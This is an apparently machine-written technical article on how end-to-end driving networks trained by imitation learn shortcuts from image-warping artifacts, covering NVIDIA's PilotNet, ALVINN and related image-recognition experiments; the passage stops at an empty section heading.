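# Shortcut learning from image augmentation artifacts in driving networks trained by imitation

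## How driving networks are taught to correct their own errors

Shortcut learning from augmentation artifacts is a failure that developers have found in neural networks that learn to steer cars from recordings of human driving. People rarely let a car wander far, so the recordings show few cars badly out of position. Developers add examples by altering recorded images to resemble the view from a car that has drifted. The alteration leaves traces, and a network can work out the correct steering from these traces instead of from the road. It then steers well in a simulator that alters images the same way, but badly on a real road, where the camera produces no such traces. Most of the direct evidence comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose research group in New Jersey built a steering system called PilotNet, and from comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot.

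### Imitation learning

Imitation learning means training a network to reproduce what a human driver did in recorded situations. The training data is a list of pairs. Each pair holds an observation $o_i$, usually a camera image, and the action $a_i$ that the driver took at that moment. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the task as

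$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i;\theta),\, a_i\big)$$

where $F$ is the network, $\theta$ its adjustable weights, and $\ell$ a penalty for the gap between the network's output and the driver's action (the label). The formula assumes that the image explains the action. That is roughly true for keeping to a lane. It breaks down at a junction, where the driver's choice depends on a destination that no camera can see.

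The network's output can be a steering command. NVIDIA's first road system, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), produced 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The inverse passes through zero on a straight road, where the radius itself would be infinite. Later versions of PilotNet output a trajectory of 100 points in space at one-metre intervals, and a separate controller steers the car along it. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that later versions use a trajectory because the same steering angle takes different cars along different paths, depending on the car's geometry, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road.

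### Why copying good driving is not enough

The human's driving determines which images the camera takes during recording, but once the network steers, its own output determines which images come next. Engineers call this a closed loop. It breaks the usual machine learning assumption that the examples a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how a network's mistakes can compound. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert's driving produces. Over T steps of its own driving, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. This bound grows with the square of T because the network has T chances to make a first mistake, after which it may see scenes unlike anything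 in its training data and keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive. If ε is one in ten thousand and the drive lasts 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.01 if each mistake is isolated, but can be as high as 1 if mistakes compound.

This is a worst case that some problems reach, but the proof doesn't show that lane keeping is one of them. Ross and colleagues also show that the growth becomes roughly linear in T if the network has a low error rate in the situations its own driving produces and the expert could recover from those situations within a few steps. So the network needs practice in the situations its mistakes lead to.

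This problem is usually called distribution shift, because the network drifts into situations it has never seen. A thought experiment from comma.ai suggests that a lack of data is not the only cause. A human drives down a long straight highway in the exact centre of the lane, and the most likely next path is straight ahead. If the car is 10 cm off centre, the most likely path is still straight ahead, because hardly anyone corrects an error that small. A network that predicts the most likely human path will therefore predict "straight" in both cases. When wind, steering lag or a rounding error moves the car a little further out, the prediction does not bring it back.

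Bojarski and colleagues give a typical standard deviation of 20 cm from the lane centre for the drivers who recorded NVIDIA's data, so the recordings must include many images taken 10 cm off centre. By comma.ai's argument, most of those images are labelled "carry on", and more recordings of the same kind would add more of the same label. The argument probably overstates the problem a little, since drivers must eventually drift back to stay in the lane, but comma.ai saw the predicted behaviour in simulation. A network trained on plain recordings mostly predicted the human's path correctly but still failed to stay on track, and it did much worse with simulated wind and steering lag.

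Newer systems still suffer from distribution shift and compounding errors. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) list both among the structural limits of imitation learning in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes the same problems in systems that score well on simulated benchmarks. Most of these systems still learn from fixed expert recordings. In closed-loop driving, one of them, SimLingo, got into situations with substantially less time to collision than those in its training data.

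### Where off-path examples come from

The network therefore lacks images taken from off the desired path with recovery labels, which give the steering or trajectory that leads the car back to it. Developers can get these labeled images in several ways.

The simplest way to get images of a car off its path is to mount more cameras. A camera to the left of the usual one records roughly what the usual one would record if the car were further left. These are real photographs, but they cover only the offsets where cameras are mounted. For positions in between, developers warp an image, applying a geometric transformation that imitates the view from another camera position or direction. The practice dates back to ALVINN, a 1989 steering network. Adding altered copies of recorded images to the training data is called augmentation, and here the altered copies simulate a car that is off its path.

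Sideways shifts alone may not be enough. Before NVIDIA's group had a car it could steer by computer, it tested a network on an off-road path using a Husky, a small wheeled robot. The robot followed the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. Bojarski and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to recover from being in the wrong place but not from pointing the wrong way. They added rotated images, made by moving every pixel left or right by the same amount, with matching steering corrections, and the robot stayed on the path. This is a single anecdote from an early prototype, but it is consistent with a network learning the particular corrections it has examples of.

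Codevilla and colleagues found that networks trained with a three-camera arrangement were not robust enough, and then tried disturbing the car during recording. Their software added a slowly rising and falling error to the driver's steering. In one example from their data, the car drifts right for about a second before the driver notices and takes another second and a half to bring it back. Only the driver's own steering is used as the training label, so the network learns the correction without learning the added error. The car really is off its path when the camera takes these images, so they don't need to be warped. Codevilla and colleagues worked in a simulator and with a one-fifth-scale truck, and Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that the technique may be too dangerous for the real world.

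The remaining option is to let the network make mistakes and then train it on the actions it should have taken. Ross and colleagues proposed a general version of this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The network drives, an expert supplies the right action for every situation it got into, and a new network trains on these pairs along with all the earlier data. Then the cycle repeats. This is called on-policy training because the situations come from the network's own driving, whereas off-policy training uses only recorded human driving.

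Having an expert label every mistake is expensive, and letting a half-trained network drive on public roads is dangerous, so on-policy training of driving networks usually takes place in a simulator. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, object that hand-built simulators miss much of the richness of real roads. The alternative is to start from real video with a resimulator, a closed-loop simulator that warps recorded video to match where the simulated car has moved. Developers can use a resimulator to test a finished network or to train one. In training, the path that the human drove serves as the correct answer wherever the simulated car ends up. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a paper on predicting vehicle trajectories, uses the same kind of label without images, pulling drifted predictions back towards the path in the original log.

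### NVIDIA's 2016 system

DAVE-2, built by Bojarski and colleagues in 2016, combines most of these pieces, and much later work followed its pattern. The recording car had three cameras behind its windshield. By the end of March 2016, the group had collected about 72 hours of driving. It kept only stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled them at ten images a second, and included a larger share of curves so that the network would not learn a bias towards driving straight.

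To augment the data, the software then drew a random shift and rotation for each altered example from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation twice that of the human drivers. The left and right cameras directly supplied the images for two of the shifts. For all other shifts and all rotations, the software warped the image from the nearest camera.

A correct warp requires the distance to everything in the scene, which a single image does not provide. The group therefore made the flat-world assumption, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This works for the road surface but distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings. The group wrote at the time that the distortions "don't pose a big problem for network training".

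The label for each altered image was the steering that would return the car to the desired position and direction in two seconds. At a highway speed of 25 metres per second, the car would correct gently over about 50 metres. Training adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between its steering and this label. On the road, the trained network used only images from the centre camera, without warping them to simulate drift.

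Before a road test, each network drove in an early resimulator. The simulator gave the network a frame of recorded video and passed its steering command to a mathematical model of the car's motion. It then calculated the car's new position and warped the next recorded frame to match. If the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. Each intervention was treated as an assumed six seconds of manual driving, so ten in 600 seconds gave a score of 90% autonomy.

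The car then steered itself for about 98% of a typical drive near the group's office, not counting lane changes and turns, and it covered ten miles of the Garden State Parkway without an intervention. These are the company's own figures from a few drives. They show that the training method could produce a network that steers a real car, but not how much of the skill came from the side cameras and how much from the warped images, because the paper does not compare networks trained with and without each. The simulator made its test images with the same warp used for the training set, which matters a great deal for what came later.

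### Which path counts as correct

The desired path can be the one the human drove (a human-trajectory label) or the marked centre of the lane, regardless of where the human drove (a lane-centre label). NVIDIA has used both. When PilotNet first switched from steering commands to trajectories, its labels followed the human's path, which software reconstructed from speed, motion-sensor and GPS data. After finding that human trajectories combined with augmentation led to poor driving on the road, the group had people mark the lane edges in the recordings and used the line midway between them.

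Suppose the human drove 20 cm to the left of the lane centre, and a warp moves the apparent view another 30 cm to the left. The human-trajectory label then leads 30 cm to the right, exactly the distance of the warp, while the lane-centre label leads 50 cm to the right. Without a warp, the human-trajectory label includes no sideways correction, but the lane-centre label still leads 20 cm to the right.

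### Shortcut learning

When the label matches the warp, the network can also get the right answer by detecting the warp. This is an example of a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions such as real use. One of the paper's examples is a network that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from the hospitals it had trained on, but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, and to predict pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

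Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. Some fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on new data from the same source and fails only when the data differs in some systematic way. The intended rule works in all these cases. In a toy experiment, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned which corners went with which label. No number of test pictures with the original arrangement could have revealed this.

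A resimulator that warps images the same way as the training data is an uninformative test of a driving network. The misleading cue is the artifact, a trace left by altering or rendering an image that would be absent from a real camera view at the same position. Goff and colleagues observe that artifacts in their simulated images vary with the distance between the recorded and simulated positions, and that a network uses this to predict the correct action. They call this "cheating or shortcut learning", citing Geirhos.

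Two other problems in driving networks are also called shortcuts but have different causes. One arises from the history of observations. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues) describes networks that see several past frames, infer from them what the car was just doing, and repeat it, so the car may keep going when a pedestrian steps out. The other arises from the route input. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports that some networks steer straight at the next navigation point, which brings a drifting car back to its lane when the point is near but cuts the corner when the point lies beyond a turn. Both cues remain available on a real drive, since a moving car always has a recent past and a navigation system can supply points on any road, whereas the artifact cue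 exists only in images that someone has altered or synthesised.

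## Why an altered image can give away the correct steering

Artifacts can serve as a shortcut only if they contain information about the correct steering. A short geometric calculation shows that an image altered by the flat-world warp contains a measurement of how far the software moved the view. With some training labels, that measurement is what the network has to output.

### What the warp does to a pole

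Take a level camera at height $h$ above a flat road, pointing straight ahead. A point on the road $Z$ metres ahead and $X$ metres to the right appears in the image at

$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{fh}{Z}$$

where $u$ counts pixels to the right of the image centre, $v$ counts rows below the horizon, and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Nearby road fills the bottom rows, and distant road sits just under the horizon.

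Now move the camera $s$ metres to the right. The point is now only $X - s$ metres to the right, so it moves left in the image by $fs/Z$ pixels. A single photograph doesn't show $Z$, but for a point on a flat road the row number supplies it, since $Z = fh/v$. Substituting gives

$$\frac{fs}{Z} = \frac{s\,v}{h}$$

The focal length cancels, so the software needs only the shift, the camera height and the row. Bojarski and colleagues describe the same rule, which is exact on a flat, empty road. The software skews the part of the image below the horizon in proportion to the distance from the horizon and leaves everything above the horizon unchanged.

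A vertical pole breaks it. Every point on the pole is at the same distance, so in a real photograph from the shifted position the whole pole moves by $fs/Z$ pixels and stays vertical. The warp treats each row of the pole below the horizon as a patch of road. The foot of the pole really is on the road and moves by the right amount. A point halfway up to the horizon moves half as far, and a point level with the horizon doesn't move at all. The pole ends up leaning at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, where

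$$\tan\theta = \frac{s\,v/h}{v} = \frac{s}{h}$$

The lean does not depend on the distance to the pole, so poles 10 m and 60 m away lean by the same angle in the same direction, as do signposts, tree trunks and the vertical edges of lorries. With a camera 1.5 m above the road and a shift of 0.5 m, the tangent of the angle is one third and the lean is about 18 degrees. A shift of 20 cm gives a lean of nearly 8 degrees. The part of a tall pole above the horizon stays upright, which leaves a kink at the horizon. PilotNet's developers aligned the top of the cropped image with the horizon, so the network received only the rows below the kink, where upright objects lean.

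The lean is enough to recover the shift, because $s = h\tan\theta$ and $h$ is constant for a given camera mounting. Near 18 degrees, an error of one degree in the lean changes the estimated shift by only about 3 cm. The lean is also visible at low resolution. Early PilotNet images had about 3.9 pixels per horizontal degree and 5.9 per vertical degree, so a pole 20 m away spans about 25 rows below the horizon, and a half-metre shift puts its foot nearly six pixels out of line with its top. The unequal pixel sizes change the apparent angle in the same way in every image, so each lean still corresponds to a single shift.

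The warp tilts every upright object by the same amount but leaves the horizon level, which distinguishes it from real causes of tilt. A crooked post leans by itself, and a car that rolls to one side tilts the horizon too.

### Why the artifact can predict the label exactly

Suppose the training images come from one camera and are labeled with human trajectories. When the software warps an image to simulate a sideways shift $s$, the label leads back by the same distance. A network that can recover $s$ from the warp can therefore determine the sideways correction exactly, whatever the road looks like.

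The road's appearance predicts this label less reliably. In the earlier example, with the human 20 cm left of the lane centre and a 30 cm warp to the left, the road looks as it would from 50 cm left of centre, but the labelled steering moves the car only 30 cm to the right. If the recording car had instead been 20 cm right of centre and the software had shifted the view 70 cm to the left, the road would look the same, but the labelled steering would move the car 70 cm to the right. A network cannot tell these two cases apart from the lane lines alone.

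How much this costs depends on the spread of the two quantities. Let the human's offset from the lane centre have a standard deviation $\sigma_d$ and the artificial shift a standard deviation $\sigma_s$, with both normally distributed and independent. The best possible estimate of the shift from the road alone then has a typical error of

$$\frac{\sigma_d\,\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_s^2}}$$

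With the 20 cm that NVIDIA gives for its drivers, and artificial shifts spread twice as widely, as for DAVE-2, the intended rule has an error of about 18 cm. The shortcut, which relies on the artifact, has an error of zero. Training that penalises squared error therefore favours the shortcut, and so does any test that uses images from the same software.

The network still has to find the road in the image, because the label also depends on the bend ahead. If the label is a steering command that brings the car back within two seconds, as in DAVE-2, the correction also depends on the car's speed. And the network can read the correction without error only if the artifact is visible. It can't use the lean of a pole, for example, if the scene contains no pole.

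Poles look upright on a real road, so a network that relied entirely on this rule would estimate a shift of zero. It would still follow bends, because it learned to do that from the road, but it would make no correction after drifting sideways. Lane-centre labels and additional cameras break the exact match between warp and label, because the correction also depends on where the human drove or which camera took the picture.

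### Rotation

Turning a camera on the spot is easier to simulate than moving it sideways. When the camera turns, how far a point moves in the image depends on where it started, not on its distance from the camera. The software can therefore compute the rotated view correctly, without making poles lean, even if it doesn't know any distances.

The uniform pixel shift that Bojarski and colleagues used for the Husky robot can reintroduce geometric errors because it only approximates a rotation. In a view 53 degrees wide, the width of PilotNet's later images, a true 5-degree turn moves points at one edge about 20% further than points in the middle. A uniform shift leaves out this stretching, and the resulting error depends on the size of the turn.

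The other complication is that turning a car also moves its camera sideways. PilotNet's standard camera position is 1.77 m in front of the rear axle, so if the software turns the simulated car by 5 degrees about that axle, the camera moves about 15 cm sideways. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road, a flat-world warp that simulates this movement tilts poles by about 6 degrees.

Even a perfect rotation leaves an empty strip where the new view extends past the edge of the recorded image. For a 5-degree turn in a 53-degree view, the strip covers about a tenth of the width. A sideways shift leaves a wedge that has no width at the horizon and widens towards the bottom of the image. The width of the empty area gives the size of the change, its side gives the direction, and its shape distinguishes a turn from a shift. A screenshot of DAVE-2's simulator shows such an area on the left, filled with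 plain green. A less conspicuous fill, such as copies of the nearest pixels, would still have an unnatural texture. Developers can avoid the empty area by recording a wider view than the network needs and cropping it, but only if the shift or turn fits within the extra margin.

### Blur, gaps and reflections

Warped pixels rarely land exactly on the pixel grid, so the software has to interpolate, or calculate new values between the recorded ones. A simple method takes a weighted average of the two nearest pixels in the row, which blurs the image slightly and smooths out some of the random noise from the camera sensor.

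The flat-world warp does this unevenly. With a half-metre shift and a camera 1.5 m high, each row moves one third of a pixel further than the row above it. Every third row moves by a whole number of pixels, so the software can copy it unchanged. In the two rows between, it mixes neighbouring pixels in proportions of two thirds and one third, which reduces the variance of the sensor noise to five ninths of the original (if neighbouring pixels have independent noise). This leaves a faint pattern of sharper and softer rows that repeats every $h/s$ rows, or every 15 rows for a shift of 10 cm. The shift can be inferred from this spacing as reliably as from a leaning pole, even on bare asphalt.

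This calculation assumes the simplest possible software. Shrinking the image after the warp would remove much of the pattern, and a different interpolation method would leave a different pattern. Still, traces of this kind would explain why NVIDIA saw networks use a shortcut even on synthetic images of a perfectly flat world, which has no upright objects for the warp to make lean.

A more careful warp estimates the distance to each part of the scene instead of assuming flat ground. Goff and colleagues describe the weaknesses of one such tool, a reprojective simulator, which moves recorded pixels to a new viewpoint using estimated depth and fills the gaps. The depth estimates are noisy. If the software puts an object at distance $\hat{Z}$ when its true distance is $Z$, the object lands in the wrong place by

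$$f s\left(\frac{1}{\hat{Z}} - \frac{1}{Z}\right)$$

pixels. The flat-world assumption is a special case of this, with one particular wrong guess about the distance of everything that isn't road. Better depth estimates make the error smaller, but whatever error remains still grows in proportion to the shift.

Correct depth wouldn't solve everything, because a moved camera should see things that the original camera couldn't. Suppose a parked car 10 m away hides part of a wall 50 m away. Moving the camera half a metre to the right uncovers a strip of wall about 2.3 degrees wide along the car's right side. The recorded frame has no pixels for that strip, so the software has to fill it in (inpainting). Larger shifts make the filled-in strip wider, and it is always on the side the camera moved towards.

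Reprojection also gets reflections wrong, because it only accounts for where surfaces are. The reflection of a street lamp in a wet road should slide across the surface as the camera moves, but reprojection leaves it fixed to the road. Goff and colleagues say that lighting artifacts are especially noticeable at night. They typically keep the simulated car within 4 m of the recorded position, because all the artifacts get worse with distance.

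### Whether networks can read traces that people cannot see

Slightly blurrier rows of asphalt are hard to see even when someone points them out, unlike a leaning pole. The evidence that networks pick up such faint traces comes from image recognition experiments, none of which involves driving. They show that networks can learn these traces, but not how often driving networks do.

Many examples of this problem come from self-supervised learning, in which software makes the training labels from the images themselves. The software might rotate a photograph by 90 degrees and train a network to predict the rotation. Researchers don't need the answer, but they hope the network will have to learn to recognise objects to find it. Driving augmentation works the same way: the software shifts an image, and the label is the reverse of the shift. In both cases the network can predict the label by detecting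 how the software altered the image.

#### Colour fringes

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, gave a network two small patches from the same photograph. The network had to predict which of eight neighbouring positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. The researchers expected some shortcuts, so they left a gap of about half a patch between the two to keep textures from running across the join. They also moved each patch randomly by up to seven pixels so that long lines would not give away the answer.

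The network still found another cue. A camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, a defect called chromatic aberration. In some cameras, the green part of the image is slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, leaving faint green and magenta fringes that vary with distance and direction from the centre of the lens. The network could use these fringes to locate each patch in the photograph, which made the patches' relative position easy to work out.

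To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the position of a single patch. Its overall accuracy was not very high, but on the 10% of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. A second comparison is more convincing, because selecting the best images would make any network look better. When the researchers removed the green-magenta component of the colours, the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321, so part of the network's success depended on those colours.

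This experiment resembles the rotation case in driving. Shifting a road image sideways amounts to cropping a different part of what the lens recorded, and the fringes move with the pixels. A network that can identify which part of the lens a patch came from could in principle infer how far the software shifted the image.

People are bad at noticing these colour fringes. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out that human vision picks up fine detail much better in brightness than in colour. Its remedy is to blur only the colour channels, which weakens the fringes but keeps the brightness detail.

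#### Interpolation

In *Representation Learning by Learning to Count*, Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro (2017) report the most direct test of resampling traces. They trained a network to produce a list of counts for an image, on the principle that the counts for the four quarters of a picture should add up to the count for the whole. To make all the inputs the same size, they shrank the whole picture by half and left the quarters at full resolution. If the network could tell a shrunken picture from an untouched quarter, it could get the sums right through a shortcut. It could measure something useless, such as the distribution of colours, and divide the result by four whenever it saw a quarter.

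The researchers trained each network with one shrinking method and tested it with the others. The table gives the mismatch between the quarters and the whole, so lower values are better.

| Method in training | Tested on bilinear | Tested on bicubic | Tested on area | Tested on Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Bicubic | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Area | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
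| Lanczos | 1.02 | 0.31 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Random mixture | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

All these methods produce small pictures that look ordinary, yet the network trained with Lanczos interpolation had more than five times as much error on bilinear images. Bilinear and area shrinking seem to leave similar traces, as do bicubic and Lanczos.

Noroozi and colleagues conclude that the network clearly learns the downsampling style. The table alone supports the slightly weaker claim that the network's features depend on the downsampling method, since an unfamiliar kind of blur could disrupt the features of a network that had never used blur as a cue. But training on a random mixture of methods also made the features more useful for detecting objects, raising the detection score to 51.4, from between 47.3 and 49.2 with a single method. We would expect this improvement if using a fixed method had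 allowed the network to learn less about the pictures.

#### Planted shortcuts

In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) added shortcuts on purpose to test how much a network learns about the real content once it has an easier cue. Their network had to predict whether a small photograph was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. To reveal which way was up, they put a tiny arrow in a corner of each picture in one version and shifted the colour channels slightly against each other in another.

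They then tested whether the network's internal features could be used to sort the pictures into ten kinds of object. Features learned from clean pictures gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for features learned with the arrow and 19.3% with the colour shift. Random guessing would score about 10%. The network had learned almost nothing about objects because it could do its training task using the arrow or colour shift alone.

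The researchers also trained a second network, called a lens, to alter the pictures slightly so that the rotation task became harder. It learned to erase the planted cues, and accuracy recovered to 76.8% and 73.5%. On ordinary photographs with no planted cue, the same method improved accuracy by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the task. Either natural shortcuts reduce accuracy much less than a cue that is always present and always right, or the method misses many of them. One-camera driving data with human-trajectory labels looks more like the planted case, because every shifted image comes with a matching label.

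#### Traces in large image models

More recently, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 networks already in use that turn images into lists of features for other software. Without changing the networks, they trained a simple linear classifier to identify from the features how each image had been processed. Using features from some networks trained to match images with text, the classifier identified the amount of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing more than 80% of the time. The interpolation method was harder to identify, but accuracy with the best networks was still well above the 25% expected from guessing among four methods.

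The researchers also tried to identify the camera's maker. They blanked out the central 95% of each picture because people may photograph different things with different cameras. From the remaining rim, all the image-text networks picked the right maker out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

These networks' features contained traces of compression and camera brand, although nobody had trained the networks to detect either. A linear classifier's success in finding these traces doesn't show that a network relies on them, so Ramos and colleagues also varied the processing of the comparison images when they used the features to recognise objects. The processing could distract from the content when images of the wrong objects had the same processing as the test image and images of the right object did not.

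In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) come closest to the driving problem because they controlled how well an invisible trace predicted the label. They assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then recompressed every training image, using its category's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. At a probability of 0%, the compression revealed nothing about the category, and at 100% the match was as strong as possible.

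The researchers trained a separate network at each of several probabilities and tested all of them on the original photographs. Weak links between compression and category caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, but stronger links caused increasingly large losses. When the test photographs were compressed by the same rule as the training images, accuracy instead rose with the strength of the link, so the networks that did worst on the original photographs did best. Similarly, a resimulator that uses the same warp as the training data tests a driving network on images that share the training set's traces, so the network can score well there and still do badly on unaltered images.

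Stojnić and colleagues also divided each network into five blocks of layers to see where the traces could be detected, and found that they were easy to detect after only two. In a network trained on normal ImageNet, the traces became harder to detect in the later blocks. When compression was strongly linked to category in the training images, the traces kept getting easier to detect through the last block. Traces of resizing also remained detectable in that network, even though the researchers had not linked resizing to the categories. The network seems to have become sensitive to low-level traces in general, so a driving network trained on one kind of artifact might pick up others too, though nobody has tested this in driving networks.

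Blurring the training images made networks noticeably less sensitive to processing traces and reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced this sensitivity further, along with sensitivity to camera traces. These measures would do little to stop a network from using a leaning pole as a cue, because the lean is still visible after blurring and without colour.

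In most of these experiments, the networks chose between a few options, such as four rotations, or between categories linked to 22 compression settings. A driving network has to output a distance or an angle, so a trace helps most if the network can measure it on a continuous scale. Only the patch-position test by Doersch and colleagues required a continuous answer, and the network did well on only some of the images. However, the colour fringes in that test are much fainter than the distortions in a flat-world warp, where a half-metre shift tilts every pole in view by 18 degrees.

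## What developers saw when their networks learned the artifacts

Driving networks were learning augmentation artifacts by the early 1990s. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. The network had only 960 input pixels, four or five hidden units, and 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. It learned in about five minutes while a person drove the van.

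The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the training data had no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but swerving in traffic is dangerous, and someone would have had to switch learning off for every swerve away from the centre and on again for the return. He altered the camera images instead.

### ALVINN's smeared lane lines

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes 14 altered copies of each camera image, seven shifted to each side in steps of 25 cm. A companion paper, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, uses random shifts of up to 1.25 m and adds rotations of up to 6 degrees. His thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992), reduces the largest shift to 0.6 m. He chose the thesis values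 by experiment, looking for enough variety for the network to learn from.

Pomerleau's thesis explains the procedure in the most detail. ALVINN's software used a flat-world warp, so a sideways shift left an empty wedge along one edge of the image. Pomerleau first filled each missing pixel from the nearest ground point that the camera had recorded. That point was usually in about the same row, so this method stretched the edge of the recorded image sideways into the gap. A white line that met the edge became a horizontal smear, and a larger shift made a longer smear.

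The steering label depended on the shift too. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point some distance $l$ ahead, roughly what the van would cover in two to three seconds, and he calculated the arc that would bring the shifted van to the same point. On a straight road, with a sideways shift $s$ and no rotation, the radius of that arc is

$$r = \frac{l^2 + s^2}{2s}$$

If $l$ is 40 m, a half-metre shift gives a radius of 1,600 m and a one-metre shift gives about 800 m. A network that could measure the smear's length could therefore work out the steering from it. According to Pomerleau, the network learned to depend on this length and drove poorly on its own because the camera produced no smears.

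He then changed the filling method. Lane lines and road edges usually run parallel to the road, so the new software filled each gap by following a line parallel to the van's original heading until it reached a recorded point. This made lane lines continue smoothly into the gap. To compare the methods, he trained one network with each on the same recordings and tested both networks on 100 other real images. The average steering error was 3.5 output units with the old method and 2.2 with the new one, a reduction of 37%.

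This comparison is better evidence than an anecdote about a bad drive, but it doesn't isolate the shortcut. The test images came from a person's driving, so the correct answer was whatever the person did, and no recovery was needed. A network that took a missing smear to mean the image hadn't been shifted would have been right. The extra error probably had another source. With so few hidden units, a network that used some of them to measure smears had fewer left to detect lane lines. Ordinary features near the edge of the image may also have resembled short smears. Unrealistic training images could also have made the network worse even if it never used the smear as a cue.

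### Grass, guardrails and structured noise

ALVINN also learned misleading cues from real features of the scene. On a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, one network drove well in the direction it had trained in but swerved from side to side on the way back. The road's edges were indistinct, so the network had relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. Pomerleau concluded that his networks tended to use any image feature that consistently correlated with the correct steering.

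Another network was trained on a short stretch of highway with grass on the left. The grass appeared as a dark triangle in the top left corner of the image and grew as the van moved left, so its size was a good guide to how far to steer right. In 32 of 180 test images, a guardrail hid the grass, and the network's steering error on those images was more than double its average for the whole set. Pomerleau judged that the van would have left the road at the guardrail.

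Adding random noise to every pixel is a standard way to keep a network from relying on quirks of its training images. Pomerleau tried several noise levels, and all of them made the steering worse. The noise hid the thin lane markings but not the big patch of grass, so the networks relied on the grass even more.

His alternative, which he called structured noise, imitated objects that appear and disappear. Three out of every four times the network was shown a training image, the software changed one area of it, usually towards the upper corners. If the spot it chose was in a patch about the size of a real feature, the software gave the whole patch a new brightness, so dark grass could turn pale like a guardrail. Otherwise it painted in a new patch, shaped partly by the weights of one of the network's hidden units, which made the patch disturb the network as much as possible for its size. After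 this training, the network's error on the guardrail images was not significantly different from its error on the whole test set.

Pomerleau dealt with the smear left by the warp by making the altered images more realistic. That couldn't fix misleading features in real scenery, so he used structured noise to make those features unreliable during training.

### PilotNet's rising scores

By 2019, NVIDIA's group had a much larger network and a resimulator to test it in. The main score was the mean distance between failures, where a failure meant that a wheel of the simulated car touched a lane boundary. By mid-2020, the software ran this test after every epoch (one pass through the training data), so each version had a score long before anyone drove it on a road. For several years, versions with better scores had also driven better on the road, and Bojarski and colleagues write that the group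 had come to assume the score was reliable.

Starting in mid-2019, more training data, adjustments to the network's architecture and changes in how the group sampled its data kept raising the score, but the real car's driving became less stable.

The first clue came when some recordings of lane changes slipped into the resimulator tests by mistake, and networks trained only to stay in their lane drove the lane changes perfectly. A network that steered by the road should have stayed in the original lane. When the recorded car starts to move left while the simulated car goes straight, the simulated car ends up to the right of the recorded one. The resimulator then has to warp each frame more than the last, and poles lean more and more. A network that steers to make the distortion disappear will follow the recorded car into the new lane. The group concluded that it had accidentally trained the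 network to choose paths that minimised the artifacts.

Ordinary recordings could not have revealed the shortcut so clearly, because in them the human's path follows the lane. This is also why the score rewarded the shortcut. A human driver keeping to a lane rarely touches its boundaries, so a simulated car that keeps returning to the human's path rarely touches them either.

Another of the group's scores, precision, would have been less forgiving. It measures how closely the car keeps to the lane centre:

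$$\text{precision} = 100 \times \frac{1\ \text{m} - d}{1\ \text{m}}$$

where $d$ is the root-mean-square distance from the centre in metres. Human drivers typically scored 66%, which corresponds to 34 cm. A network that retraced the human's path exactly would also get 66%, while the PilotNet versions of mid-2020 typically reached 80%, or 20 cm. But the group could still measure precision only in simulation, so it had no road figure to set beside it.

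### How choosing by score favoured the shortcut

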